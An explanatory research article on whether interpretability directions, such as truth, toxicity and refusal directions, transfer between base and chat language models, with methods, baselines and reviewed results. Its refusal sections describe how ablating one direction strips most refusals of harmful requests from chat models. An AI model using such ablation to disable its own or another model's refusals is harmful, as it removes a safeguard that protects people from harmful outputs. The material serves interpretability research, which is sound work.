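# Transferring probes, steering vectors and refusal directions between base and chat models

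## Base models, chat models and directions inside them

A large language model starts out as a base model, a network that has learned from a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its developers then train it further, and this later training, post-training for short, produces a chat model: one that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Many developers publish both versions. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for instance, have the same architecture and differ only in the values of their weights. (Papers often say "instruct model" where this text says chat model.)

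A researcher can find something inside one model of such a pair, most often a direction in the space of its internal states that represents a concept such as truth or harm, and test whether it still works in the other. Transfer from the base model to the chat model is called forward transfer, and the reverse is called backward transfer. Researchers run these tests partly because a tool built once might work on both models, and partly to learn whether post-training builds new representations or reuses those from pretraining. If it mostly reuses them, whatever else the model learned in pretraining, including things the developers wanted gone, is probably still there.

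### From base model to chat model

Give a base model a question and it continues the text. The continuation may be an answer, or it may be three more questions, since both occur in the documents it learned from. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Preference training often comes next. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses prompts that come with a better and a worse answer, and adjusts the weights to lower this loss:

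L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model in training gives to answer y after prompt x, and π₀ is the same probability in a frozen copy of the model saved before this stage. The better answer is y₊, the worse one is y₋, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls as training raises the probability of y₊ relative to y₋, compared with the frozen copy. Many recipes end with reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that score well with a learned judge or an automatic check.

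Some developers also release intermediate checkpoints. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with both SFT-only versions and the finished chat models, which makes it possible to tell roughly which stage introduced a change.

During post-training and later use, software wraps each conversation in a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens. These markers open and close the user's turn, then open the assistant's turn. The model still predicts the next token, but the likely next token is now the first word of an answer. In a language model of this type, the computation at one token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the markers after the user's text are the last places where the network can process the whole request before the answer begins. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took their measurements at those tokens in *Refusal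 in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. A base model can process the same string, but next-token prediction on ordinary documents gives the markers no special role, so anyone who compares the two models has to decide whether to use the template on both.

### Activations and directions

For every token, every layer of the network produces a vector, the activation. In GPT-2 medium, a small and much-studied model, there are 24 layers and each activation is a list of 1,024 numbers. The activations at issue here all come from the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and writes to. Write x for the vector at token i on entry to layer l. The layer makes two additions:

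x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. Both only add to the residual stream, so a vector that layer 5 adds remains part of every later layer's input unless some later layer adds its opposite. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token. From here on, h stands for an activation in the residual stream.

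Much interpretability work rests on the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in this space. The usual way to get such a direction is the difference in means. Choose a set A of inputs that have some property and a set B that lack it, record h at one layer and one token position for all of them, and subtract the averages:

r = mean(h on set A) − mean(h on set B)

If A contains true statements and B contains false ones, r is a candidate truth direction. Using harmful requests for A and harmless ones for B gives the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues used to switch refusals on and off in chat models.

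Averaging cancels out random variation within each set but keeps every systematic difference between the sets, including those the researcher didn't have in mind. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) looked for the direction that separates AI-written from human-written German texts and found one that worked well in newspaper articles. The corresponding direction in short chat messages pointed slightly the other way. The cosine similarity between the two was about −0.2, where 1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite. A classifier fitted on the news articles sorted the chat messages in the wrong order, so the direction found in those articles was not a direction for AI authorship in general.

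### Reading, adding and removing a direction

Once a researcher has r, three operations cover most of what follows. A probe turns an activation into a probability that the property is present:

p = σ(h·r + b)

The dot product h·r measures how far the activation extends along r, and b sets the threshold. The vector in a probe need not be a difference in means. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained theirs on a public set of more than 560,000 comments with toxicity labels, and reached over 91 per cent accuracy in each of four models. Du and colleagues used the difference in means as r and dropped b.

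Addition pushes the activation along the direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + a·r

The number a sets the strength and sign of the push, and r in this role is a steering vector. Ablation removes whatever component the activation has along the direction. With r̂ for r scaled to length one,

h′ = h − r̂(r̂·h)

Arditi and colleagues add r only at the layer they took it from, but they ablate it at every layer, which keeps later layers from reintroducing it.

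Suppose activations have three dimensions instead of a thousand, and those on set A average (3, 1, 0) while those on set B average (1, 1, 0). Then r = (2, 0, 0) and r̂ = (1, 0, 0). The averages differ only in the first coordinate, and the 1 they share in the second cancels out. Take a new activation, h = (2.5, 1, 0.4). With b = −4, which puts the threshold halfway between the two averages, the probe gives σ(5 − 4) = 0.73, so h probably belongs with A. Adding r with a = 1 to the average of B gives (3, 1, 0), the average of A. Ablating r from h leaves (0, 1, 0.4), whose first coordinate is 0, while typical members of B have a 1 there. Because ablation removes the whole component along r, it can move an activation past the set that lacks the property, to values that rarely occur in the model.

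Probes and interventions support different conclusions. A good probe shows that information about the property is available in the activations, but the reason may be trivial. Laubrock's probes on the chat messages did about as well on the average input embedding (the token vectors before any layer has acted) as deep in the network, and a classifier that only counted words did at least as well. Addition and ablation test a stronger claim, because the model's output has to change. But a large enough push along almost any direction will change the output in some way, so the size of the push and the kind of change both matter.

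### Sparse autoencoders

To take a difference in means, a researcher must already have a concept in mind and examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without being told what to look for. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few items from a large dictionary:

h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The vectors d₁ to dₙ are the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than h has coordinates, and c is a constant offset. For each activation, the SAE computes the strengths f₁ to fₙ, nearly all of which are zero. Training pushes the sum to match the original activation while penalising the use of many entries at once, which researchers hope will yield entries with a recognisable meaning. Each entry is called a latent, or feature, and has a fixed direction and a strength that varies from token to token. Researchers interpret a latent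 by reading the passages where its strength is highest. One latent might respond to French text and another to apologies. These labels are interpretations and can be wrong, and the dictionary depends on the texts used to train it. A crosscoder is a variant that learns one dictionary from two models at once, so it can be used to compare base and chat models directly.

### What post-training could change

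The question of whether post-training creates new representations conflates three changes that can happen separately. Post-training could change which concepts the model represents, where representing a concept means that activations shift in a consistent direction when the concept is present. It could keep the direction but change which inputs produce a high value along it. Or it could keep both and change what a high value causes in later layers and the output. Reweighting is the view that post-training changes when existing representations activate and what they cause, but does not create new ones.

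Single neurons show the difference well. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, write the output of an MLP layer as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ g(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

The vector kᵢ determines which inputs activate neuron i (g is a fixed nonlinear function), and vᵢ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream. In GPT-2 medium, they found neurons whose vᵢ makes insults and swearing more likely. They then trained the model with DPO to be less toxic, and its average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The vectors vᵢ hardly changed, but the residual stream shifted so that it no longer lined up with the vectors kᵢ, and the neurons fired less. When they made kᵢ ten times longer for seven of these neurons in the trained model, the score rose to 0.458, so the model still had its representations of toxic language.

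Laubrock's authorship study is closer to a change in downstream effect. He asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether each text came from a person or an AI. Probes could tell the two kinds of text apart in every model, but the models mostly could not do so in their answers. On an identical prompt, the post-trained model did worse than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average loss was 0.34 (95 per cent interval 0.11 to 0.56) in d′, a measure of how well a judge separates two classes, where 0 is chance. He then fine-tuned one base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without some 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements mixed in. The extra judgements shifted the answers in the direction of their labels but hardly changed the probe results at the text itself. The models are fairly small, at 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the average loss has many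 exceptions. Still, the results are hard to describe without distinguishing what a model represents from how it uses that information in its answers.

Any vector with 1,024 entries exists in the activation space of GPT-2 medium, trained or untrained, so a direction from a chat model is never literally new to its base model. Calling it present in the base model has to mean that the base model's activations vary along it when the concept varies, or that the base model's later layers respond to it appropriately. Either can be true without the other, and a probe tests only for the first. Post-training can also combine several old directions into one that the base model never used as a unit. Whether that counts as building a new direction or reusing old ones is partly a matter of definition, and papers that seem to disagree about reweighting sometimes disagree about this definition instead.

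### Why a direction can carry over at all

Comparing directions across two models makes sense only if the coordinates mean the same thing in both. They do not if the models started from different random weights. One could rotate the whole residual stream of one model, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get essentially the same outputs, so the same list of numbers need not have the same meaning in both models. A chat model, however, starts from the base model's weights. Post-training changes those weights in small steps, and nothing in the process favors rotating the space.

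Measurements fit this expectation. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its values before DPO. Yang and colleagues found a similarity of 0.99 for the vectors that MLP neurons write, in four models up to the size of Llama-3.1-8B. Both groups suspect that the frozen copy in the DPO loss keeps the weights from changing much. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) copied activations from fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B into the original model while it worked on a task. The original got better at the task, which could not happen if the two used different coordinates.

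Still, the runs with near-identical weights were short and had a single aim (Lee and colleagues' training converged after about 6,000 pairs). A full post-training pipeline can change the weights more, and the loss in ordinary SFT doesn't include a frozen copy of the model. Small weight changes also add up. In the Mistral-7B model that Yang and colleagues trained, the typical neuron's activation shifted by almost 17 per cent, although the vectors it writes had barely changed.

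If a chat model inherits its coordinates from the base model, a direction found in the base model should keep working wherever post-training did not disturb it. One successful transfer is therefore weak evidence about how post-training produces the behaviour that distinguishes chat models. A failure is less expected and so more informative, but it is not enough on its own to determine whether the representation, its triggers or its effects have changed.

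### Where the reweighting idea came from

The idea took shape in three papers from late 2023 and early 2024. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used toy models whose abilities they could specify. They took a model that had learned to count the letter a in a string and fine-tuned it to count b, on data where there was always one more b than a, so the simplest solution was to keep counting a's and add one. The models learned roughly this, as a thin "wrapper" around the old ability, and removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the original counting. Small story-writing models that had learned to avoid plot twists likewise relearned them within 30 to 300 training steps. Prakash and colleagues studied a real model, Llama-7B, on entity tracking, a task in which the model is told which object is in which of seven boxes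 and must say what a certain box contains. A set of 72 attention heads was enough to perform the task, and the same heads alone recovered 88 to 97 per cent of the performance of three fine-tuned versions. In Lee and colleagues' toxicity study, preference training left the old vectors in place and the model bypassed them.

All three findings have complications. Jain and colleagues could sometimes alter the underlying computation itself by using a larger learning rate. When Prakash and colleagues searched afresh for the entity-tracking heads in the two versions trained on arithmetic, they found 175, roughly the original 72 plus a hundred more. Later work has mostly questioned whether the wrapper is thin. Yang and colleagues repeated the toxicity experiment in four models and found that reduced activity in toxic neurons explains only 2.5 to 24 per cent of the improvement. Most of it came from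 slight shifts across all the MLP neurons, including many that push away from toxic language and became more active. In the two models for which Laubrock could follow the authorship judgement stage by stage, the weights responsible for the change were in the early layers, where one would not expect to find a wrapper around a finished computation. Both results are compatible with reweighting, but they suggest that it is less superficial than it seemed and harder to undo by deleting a handful of neurons.

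Zhou and colleagues proposed a related claim about behaviour in 2023, the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and alignment teaches it which format to answer in. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues restate it as the claim that, given a pretrained model, a short program is enough to do well on many hard tasks. They find that such programs can take up gigabytes for a base model and shrink by several orders of magnitude after post-training.

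How much new behaviour post-training creates may depend more on the particular run than on the method. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that SFT on good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify behaviour it could already produce. If so, a transfer result from one chat model may not hold for another that was trained differently from the same base model.

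## How transfer is measured and what it must be compared with

A full transfer test tries each model's direction in both the base model and the chat model, for four runs in total. The runs that test a direction in the model it came from are easy to skip, but they are needed to interpret a failed transfer. If a refusal direction from the base model can't change refusals in the base model, its failure in the chat model is hardly evidence about post-training, because the direction may have been poor from the start.

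### Cosine similarity

The cheapest comparison doesn't involve trying the direction out at all. The researcher extracts one direction from each model, using the same inputs, and computes

cos(r₁, r₂) = (r₁ · r₂) / (|r₁| |r₂|)

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so intuition from two or three dimensions is a bad guide to cosine similarity. The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions is a sum of d small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so the cosine is typically around 1/√d. In Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports similar measurements, with mean absolute cosines of 0.011 to 0.015 for random directions. A cosine of 0.34 is therefore about twenty times what chance would typically give. Yet 0.34² is only 0.12, so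 88 per cent of the squared length of one direction is perpendicular to the other. It is therefore accurate to describe two such directions as either clearly related or mostly different.

Whether the 88 per cent matters depends on which part of the vector produces the effect. The tool-calling study split vectors that make a model choose one software tool over another into parts parallel and perpendicular to the output direction for the tool's name. The parallel part, rescaled to the full vector's length, steered both base and chat models. A transferred direction could usefully be split the same way, with the receiving model's own direction as the reference.

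A low cosine between two vectors doesn't prove that they do different things. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), steering vectors trained for the same task in the same model with different random seeds had low cosines with each other.

The cosine between two directions also depends on how the coordinates are scaled. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compares the direction from safe to unsafe prompts in four base models with the same direction in each developer's chat model and in a reasoning model trained from the same base on text curated with DeepSeek-R1. In one family, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts Tsatsos held out, because a few coordinates of the residual stream have enormous values and dominate the sum. After he divided each coordinate by its standard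 deviation in the base model, the cosine stayed at about 0.82.

Chance is the wrong comparison for a base model and its own descendant, because the inherited weights make a high cosine the default. Tsatsos also looked at models trained from these base models by reinforcement learning alone and found a cosine of at least 0.999. He dropped them from the study because models that have barely changed can't be used to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

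A better comparison is with directions for unrelated properties in the same pair of models. Tsatsos built 38 of these, from labels such as whether the prompt starts with "How" or is longer than the median. In the reasoning models, the safety direction had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, but the unrelated directions had mostly rotated by about as much, so the rotation wasn't specific to safety. A concept's rotation is more informative when it is much larger or much smaller than that of the unrelated directions. Du and colleagues found such a contrast in Llama-3.1-8B, where the refusal direction changed greatly between the base and chat models while the truth direction hardly moved.

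Controls would also help with comparisons across model families. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) extracted a direction for explaining things by analogy from seven base models and their chat versions. The cosine similarity between the base and chat directions was 0.94 to 0.97 in the Qwen-2.5 pairs and 0.37 to 0.66 in the Gemma-2 pairs. We would need the same measurement for unrelated directions in the Gemma pairs to tell whether post-training changed the analogy direction in particular or directions in general.

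### Probe accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of examples that a probe puts on the correct side of its threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often called AUC) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If post-training raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and AUROC don't change, but the probe can start to flag everything.

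Moving Tsatsos's probes unchanged from base to reasoning models changed their AUROC by between −0.015 and +0.042 on OR-Bench, a public prompt set that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. But the share of those harmless requests that the probes flagged rose from 29–42 per cent to 38–68 per cent. Anyone using the probes as a monitor would call that a failure. For judging whether the two models represent harm in a similar way, AUROC is the relevant measure because it depends only on how the probes rank the prompts.

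AUROC also compresses differences near the top of its range. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve of equal width, the distance between the two curves, in units of that width, is

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Say the receiving model's own probe reaches 0.93 and the transferred one 0.90. That looks like a tie, but d′ falls from 2.09 to 1.81, so the transferred probe keeps 87 per cent of the separation. This happens to be what geometry predicts for a rotation of 30 degrees, whose cosine is 0.87, if each class forms a round cloud. Tsatsos's transferred probes did better than that in the reasoning models: they kept 88 to 98 per cent where the angles predicted 82 to 86. Part of the rotation probably went into directions that the probe ignores. The margin is uncertain, as it rests on four model families, but it is a reason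 to test a probe directly instead of inferring its fate from a cosine.

The choice of token matters at least as much. Laubrock moved his authorship probes between base and final models in six families. At the text tokens, the average loss in d′ did not exceed 0.15 at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the loss averaged 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. A researcher who looked only at the text tokens would conclude that post-training had changed almost nothing. The small losses at those tokens are also weaker evidence of transfer than they look, because the probes reached the maximum score in 89 per cent of the measurements on the textbook summaries, and a probe at its maximum can get somewhat worse without its score falling.

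Laubrock also rescaled each model's activations by that model's own statistics, whereas Tsatsos reused the base model's scaling. Laubrock's procedure isolates the direction, while Tsatsos's is closer to what happens when somebody uses an old probe on a new model.

Sometimes a probe transfers poorly because of a flaw in the probe itself. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes on an early pretraining checkpoint to forecast a model's benchmark results from its internals, then applied them to later checkpoints. One probe design kept an AUROC of about 0.75 up to the final checkpoint, while another fell from 0.67 to 0.56. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) took a sensible precaution. It confirmed that its truth probes worked on held-out data (AUROC 0.947 and 0.966 in two models) before freezing them and applying them to fine-tuned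 versions. Without that step, a poor score after fine-tuning could mean that the probe had overfitted.

### Changes in the output

Researchers usually measure refusal as the share of responses that count as refusals. Du and colleagues counted responses that open with phrases such as "I can't" or "I am sorry". This method is easy to run and reproduce, but it misses refusals worded differently and includes responses that apologise and then comply. It is less reliable for base models, which may continue a prompt with a story in which somebody apologises.

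The alternative is to have another language model judge each response. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with a human annotator on 248 of 250 responses, and both disagreements were about whether a refusal was partial or full. Qualities other than refusal are harder to judge. Xu checked his judge's ratings of analogies against those of 15 people and found a rank correlation of 0.66 overall, ranging from 0.50 on Llama's responses to 0.81 on Qwen's. A judge that works well on tidy chat answers needs to be checked again on the rambling output of a steered base model.

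If a task has two possible answers, one can measure a steering vector's effect without generating text by computing how much it changes the log-odds of the answers, log(P(yes)/P(no)). This detects effects too small to alter the text. But the average change across inputs can hide cases where the vector has the opposite of the intended effect, so *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also measures the share of inputs that move in the wrong direction.

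Laubrock's data show two further problems with comparing log-odds between base and chat models. The Gemma 3 base models put only 18 to 32 per cent of their probability on "True" and "False" combined, so a large change in the ratio could concern answers the model would seldom give. Post-trained models also produce more extreme log-odds in general. Among texts of the same class, the standard deviation was 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 after post-training, so a shift of 1 that would be large for a base model may be modest for a post-trained one.

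The broadest measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to the chat model:

KL = Σₜ p(t) log( p(t) / q(t) )

Here p(t) is the probability the chat model gives to token t as the next one, and q(t) is the probability the steered base model gives it. The sum is zero if the two distributions are identical. KL can be computed without choosing a behaviour to look for, so it doesn't show which behaviour changed. A vector that gives a base model the layout and tone of an assistant may reduce KL greatly without producing any refusals. A refusal direction may mainly affect the first few tokens of the answer, and that effect may disappear when KL is averaged over hundreds of tokens. Xu instead used KL between the steered and unsteered outputs of one model, to see whether a direction has any effect even when the text is too poor to grade. This is useful for base models, but a vector that only scrambles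 the output also raises this KL.

### Recovered share

These measures come in different units and the models start from different places, so it helps to put the results on one scale. The recovered share is

recovered share = (transferred − untouched) / (native − untouched)

where "native" is the score with the receiving model's own direction. Take an invented model that refuses 2 per cent of harmless requests when nobody intervenes. Adding its own refusal direction raises this to 92 per cent, a direction from the other model raises it to 65, and a random direction of equal length to 5. The transferred direction recovers (65 − 2)/(92 − 2) = 70 per cent of the native effect. The random one recovers (5 − 2)/(92 − 2), about 3 per cent.

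The share of the native effect recovered becomes unstable when that effect is small, and it depends on whether the direction is added or ablated. In one SFT model that Du and colleagues tested, the base model's refusal direction recovered 85 per cent of the native effect when they added it and nothing when they ablated it, though even ablating the native direction only reduced refusals from 99 to 79 per cent. Laubrock got shares both above 100 per cent and below 0 when he exchanged activations between checkpoints, and he noted that a model already at its maximum score compresses the scale.

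The result of a transfer test also depends on the quality of the native direction used for comparison. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared directions extracted from activations with a shift learned by training on 400 instructions. Over nine behaviours, the trained shift scored 0.68 and the best extracted direction 0.17. A transferred direction could therefore match the best extracted direction and still reach only a quarter of the trained shift's score. Likewise, when an extracted direction fails, a working direction may still exist.

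### Baselines

The receiving model's own direction shows how large an effect was available. Random directions of equal length show how much of the effect any push would have produced, which is sometimes all of it. *CogBias* (2026) steered models with directions meant to reduce cognitive biases, then repeated the test with 100 random directions. It found no statistically significant difference between the learned and random directions in any of the eight combinations of direction and model. The learned directions did reduce bias, but apparently by disturbing the model.

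Random directions can also worsen a result that the real one improves. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the real vectors raised a model's judgement score from 3.48 to 3.82 in one test, while all ten random sets pushed it below 3, so the direction clearly mattered. One random draw isn't enough to show that a direction matters, as *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) concedes about its single random control, which changed the outcome by 7 to 8 percentage points at the two highest strengths.

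In a space with thousands of dimensions, most random vectors point in directions along which activations hardly vary, and the network may respond to them less than to a push along a direction it uses. Laubrock therefore drew 50 controls from the 20 directions in which the activations vary most. He made another 50 by randomly splitting the texts of each class in half and taking the difference in means between the halves. This is the usual method, except that the two halves don't differ systematically in the concept.

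Directions for unrelated concepts are a stricter control than noise, because the model uses them. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model stops to reconsider. They measured it by how often "wait" and "hmm" occur. Adding noise alone noticeably changed how often "Wait" appeared, so they also tried vectors for other reasoning steps, such as deduction. Their backtracking vector had a much larger effect than any of these.

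Probes need their own controls because a linear probe with 4,096 weights can usually fit any labelling of 450 prompts, which makes its training accuracy uninformative. A probe retrained on shuffled labels should perform at chance on held-out data. If it doesn't, information is leaking between the training and test sets. It is equally important to compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the words. Both models receive the same words, so a probe that merely detects keywords should transfer easily without showing that the models share concepts. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, which pairs questions like how to kill a Python process with questions about killing a person. His base-model probes scored 0.88 to 0.93 there, against 0.73 for the best text classifier. On OR-Bench the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20.

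Prompts and templates should also match. If the chat model gets its template and the base model gets plain text, any difference between them may come from the format. Tsatsos and Laubrock both gave the two models identical plain prompts for their main comparisons, which meant running the chat models outside their normal format. The wording of the prompt also affects results. The average decline that Laubrock found in the models' authorship answers also appeared with two variations of the prompt, but only 8 of the 18 individual comparisons showed a decline with all three versions.

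Finally, one has to search over layers and strengths, and should do the same for the random controls. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours. As strength increased, the target trait typically became more pronounced and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. The separation between positive and negative examples did not predict success (r = −0.045). The best strength also differs between models. Xu's Gemma-2 chat models peaked at 1.0 and collapsed from 1.5, while the Qwen-2.5 ones were still improving at 2.0. A test at a fixed strength of 2.0 would have found a failure in Gemma-2 and a success in Qwen-2.5. Picking the best of many settings inflates the score, so Xu chose layers on 100 prompts and reported scores on 300 others.

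### What each outcome supports

A direction can work for steering a model but not for reading its activations, or the reverse. Ward and colleagues' vector from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack, but high values along it did not reliably coincide with backtracking. Xu could extract the analogy direction from the Gemma-2 base models, but adding it to their activations had almost no effect.

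One-way transfer is harder to interpret because a direction can fail in its source model or in the target model. A base model that rarely refuses gives few clean examples of refusal, so its direction may be too noisy to work in either model. That would look like backward-only transfer even if post-training had built nothing new. The table applies only if the direction works in its source model and passes the controls above.

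| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only | The receiving model's activations still vary along the direction when the concept varies | Whether later layers use that information |
| Steers only | Later layers respond to the direction | Whether the model normally relies on it, or has other triggers for the same behaviour |
| Reads and steers | The two models share the representation and at least some of its effects | Whether post-training changed which inputs activate it, and whether the behaviour depends on it (which takes ablation) |
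| Neither | This direction does not carry over at the layers and strengths tested | Whether a trained vector or a different extraction would work |
| Forward only | The chat model still responds to something inherited, and its own direction differs in a way that matters to the base model | Whether the difference is a new concept or a new combination of old ones, and whether the base model can produce the behaviour at all |
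| Backward only | The base model can already respond to the chat model's direction | Whether post-training built that direction or made an old one easier to extract |

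## Refusal directions

Much of the debate about what post-training builds has been about refusal. Refusal seems a good candidate for a behaviour that comes from post-training alone, because base models continue documents, and few documents show an assistant declining a harmful request. Interventions on base models in 2024 suggested that some of them already had the mechanism, while a 2025 comparison that included some of the same models seemed to find the opposite.

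### One direction in thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues extracted candidate refusal directions from 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they tested candidates from many layers and template tokens and kept the one that controlled refusal best. That single direction was enough to suppress most refusals of harmful requests and to induce refusals of harmless ones. If a model had separate mechanisms for refusing requests about fraud and weapons, removing one direction would have left many refusals in place.

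In an appendix, they compared four chat models with their base models. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through both models in each pair and measured the cosine similarity between the activations and the chat model's refusal direction. In the base models too, activations on harmful instructions aligned with the direction, and those on harmless instructions aligned much less.

This is backward transfer only for reading, because Arditi and colleagues did not add or ablate anything in the base models. They assumed that base models don't refuse. Their measurement is therefore consistent with two accounts. The base model may have a refusal mechanism that seldom activates, or it may only represent that a request is harmful, and post-training later makes refusals depend on that representation. The cosine can't distinguish these accounts because the chat model's direction comes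 from contrasting harmful and harmless requests, so any representation of harm that the two models share would contribute to the cosine.

### Refusals in base models

Later in 2024, other researchers tested whether base models refuse harmful requests. They gave 100 such requests to the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and an older model, LLaMA 1 7B, and counted as refusals the responses that opened with phrases such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48 per cent on average and the chat models 90 per cent. Both averaged 3 per cent on harmless requests, so the base models were already refusing selectively.

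The 48 per cent figure is unstable because small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output a lot. Qwen's base model worked with the chat template, but Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense, so the researchers altered the template slightly for it. Du and colleagues later used a different set of harmful requests and a plain-text prompt, and measured a refusal rate of 21 per cent in the Llama-3.1-8B base model. Both figures conflict with the view that refusal is absent before post-training.

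The 2024 experiments then extracted one refusal direction from each base model and one from its chat version, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, and applied each direction to the base model. Adding either direction raised refusals of harmful requests to over 88 per cent, and also made the base models refuse harmless requests. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating either direction removed nearly all of the base model's original refusals.

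The ablation result is stronger evidence than the steering result. Steering can make a model refuse through a mechanism it never uses on its own, and the researchers tuned the steering strength without reporting random directions for comparison. Removing the chat model's direction should stop the base model's refusals only if they depended on it, since removing one arbitrary direction among thousands normally has very little effect. For Gemma and Qwen, this is good evidence that post-training strengthened a mechanism the base model already used. The LLaMA 1 results were less clear, and how much the Gemma and Qwen results depend on assistant-style text in the pretraining data is a separate question.

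### The forward test

Du and colleagues took the refusal direction from the base model and tested it in the chat model. Their main test was on Llama-3.1-8B. They extracted directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, chose the layer and token using Arditi and colleagues' procedure, and tested on 100 other instructions of each kind.

The base model's direction has a very low cosine similarity with the one from Meta's finished chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and had little effect there. Untouched, this model refused no harmless requests. Its own direction raised that to 100 per cent and the base model's direction to 8 per cent, so the recovered share is

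(0.08 − 0.00) / (1.00 − 0.00) = 8 per cent

On harmful requests, the model refused 98 per cent when untouched, 1 per cent after ablation of its own direction, and 95 per cent after ablation of the base model's:

(0.95 − 0.98) / (0.01 − 0.98) = 3 per cent

With 100 test prompts, a drop from 98 to 95 refusals is within sampling error, so the ablation result is indistinguishable from no transfer.

Adding the direction to the base model, from which it was extracted, raised refusals of harmless requests from 1 to 59 per cent. The 59 per cent may be an overestimate, because the list of phrases counted as refusals includes openings as general as "I don't". Ablating the direction lowered the base model's refusals of harmful requests only from 21 to 17 per cent. The direction could therefore induce refusals in the base model, but there is little sign that the model's own refusals depended on it. This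 makes the direction's failure under ablation in the chat model weak evidence about what post-training did, and its failure under addition is stronger evidence.

In the SFT-only model, adding the base model's direction led to refusals of 85 per cent of harmless requests, more than in the base model itself. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model is more prone to refuse in general and that DPO may have reduced this tendency in the instruct model. But the SFT model comes from Tülu 3, an open post-training project that started from the same base model and used its own data, so it is not an earlier stage of the instruct model. The two chat models differ in every part of their post-training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training objective on refusal.

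Du and colleagues also moved the SFT model's direction into Meta's instruct model, which was trained from the same base model. Adding the direction made the instruct model refuse 98 per cent of harmless requests, and ablating it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98 to 36 per cent. The two post-training runs had therefore produced refusal directions that were interchangeable for inducing refusal and substantially so for suppressing it. This could be because the training examples were similar, since assistants tend to decline in similar words. It could also be because the base model's existing structure largely determines where refusal ends up. The low cosine between the base and chat directions doesn't rule out this second explanation, because post-training may have used a different structure from the one that the base model's own difference in means picks up.

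The same team ran smaller tests on the chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. Here are the recovered shares that follow from all their refusal scores:

| Receiving model | Source of the direction | Recovered share, addition on harmless requests | Recovered share, ablation on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Base model | 8% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SFT model | 98% | 64% |
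| Llama-3.1-8B SFT (Tülu 3) | Base model | 85% | 0% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | Base model | 37% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | Base model | 10% | 11% |

Du and colleagues conclude that neither the Qwen nor the Gemma base direction can successfully change the chat model's behaviour. This is right for Gemma, but most people would call the Qwen ablation result a successful transfer. Removing the base direction lowered refusals of harmful requests from 85 to 13 per cent, and removing the chat model's own direction lowered them to 4 per cent.

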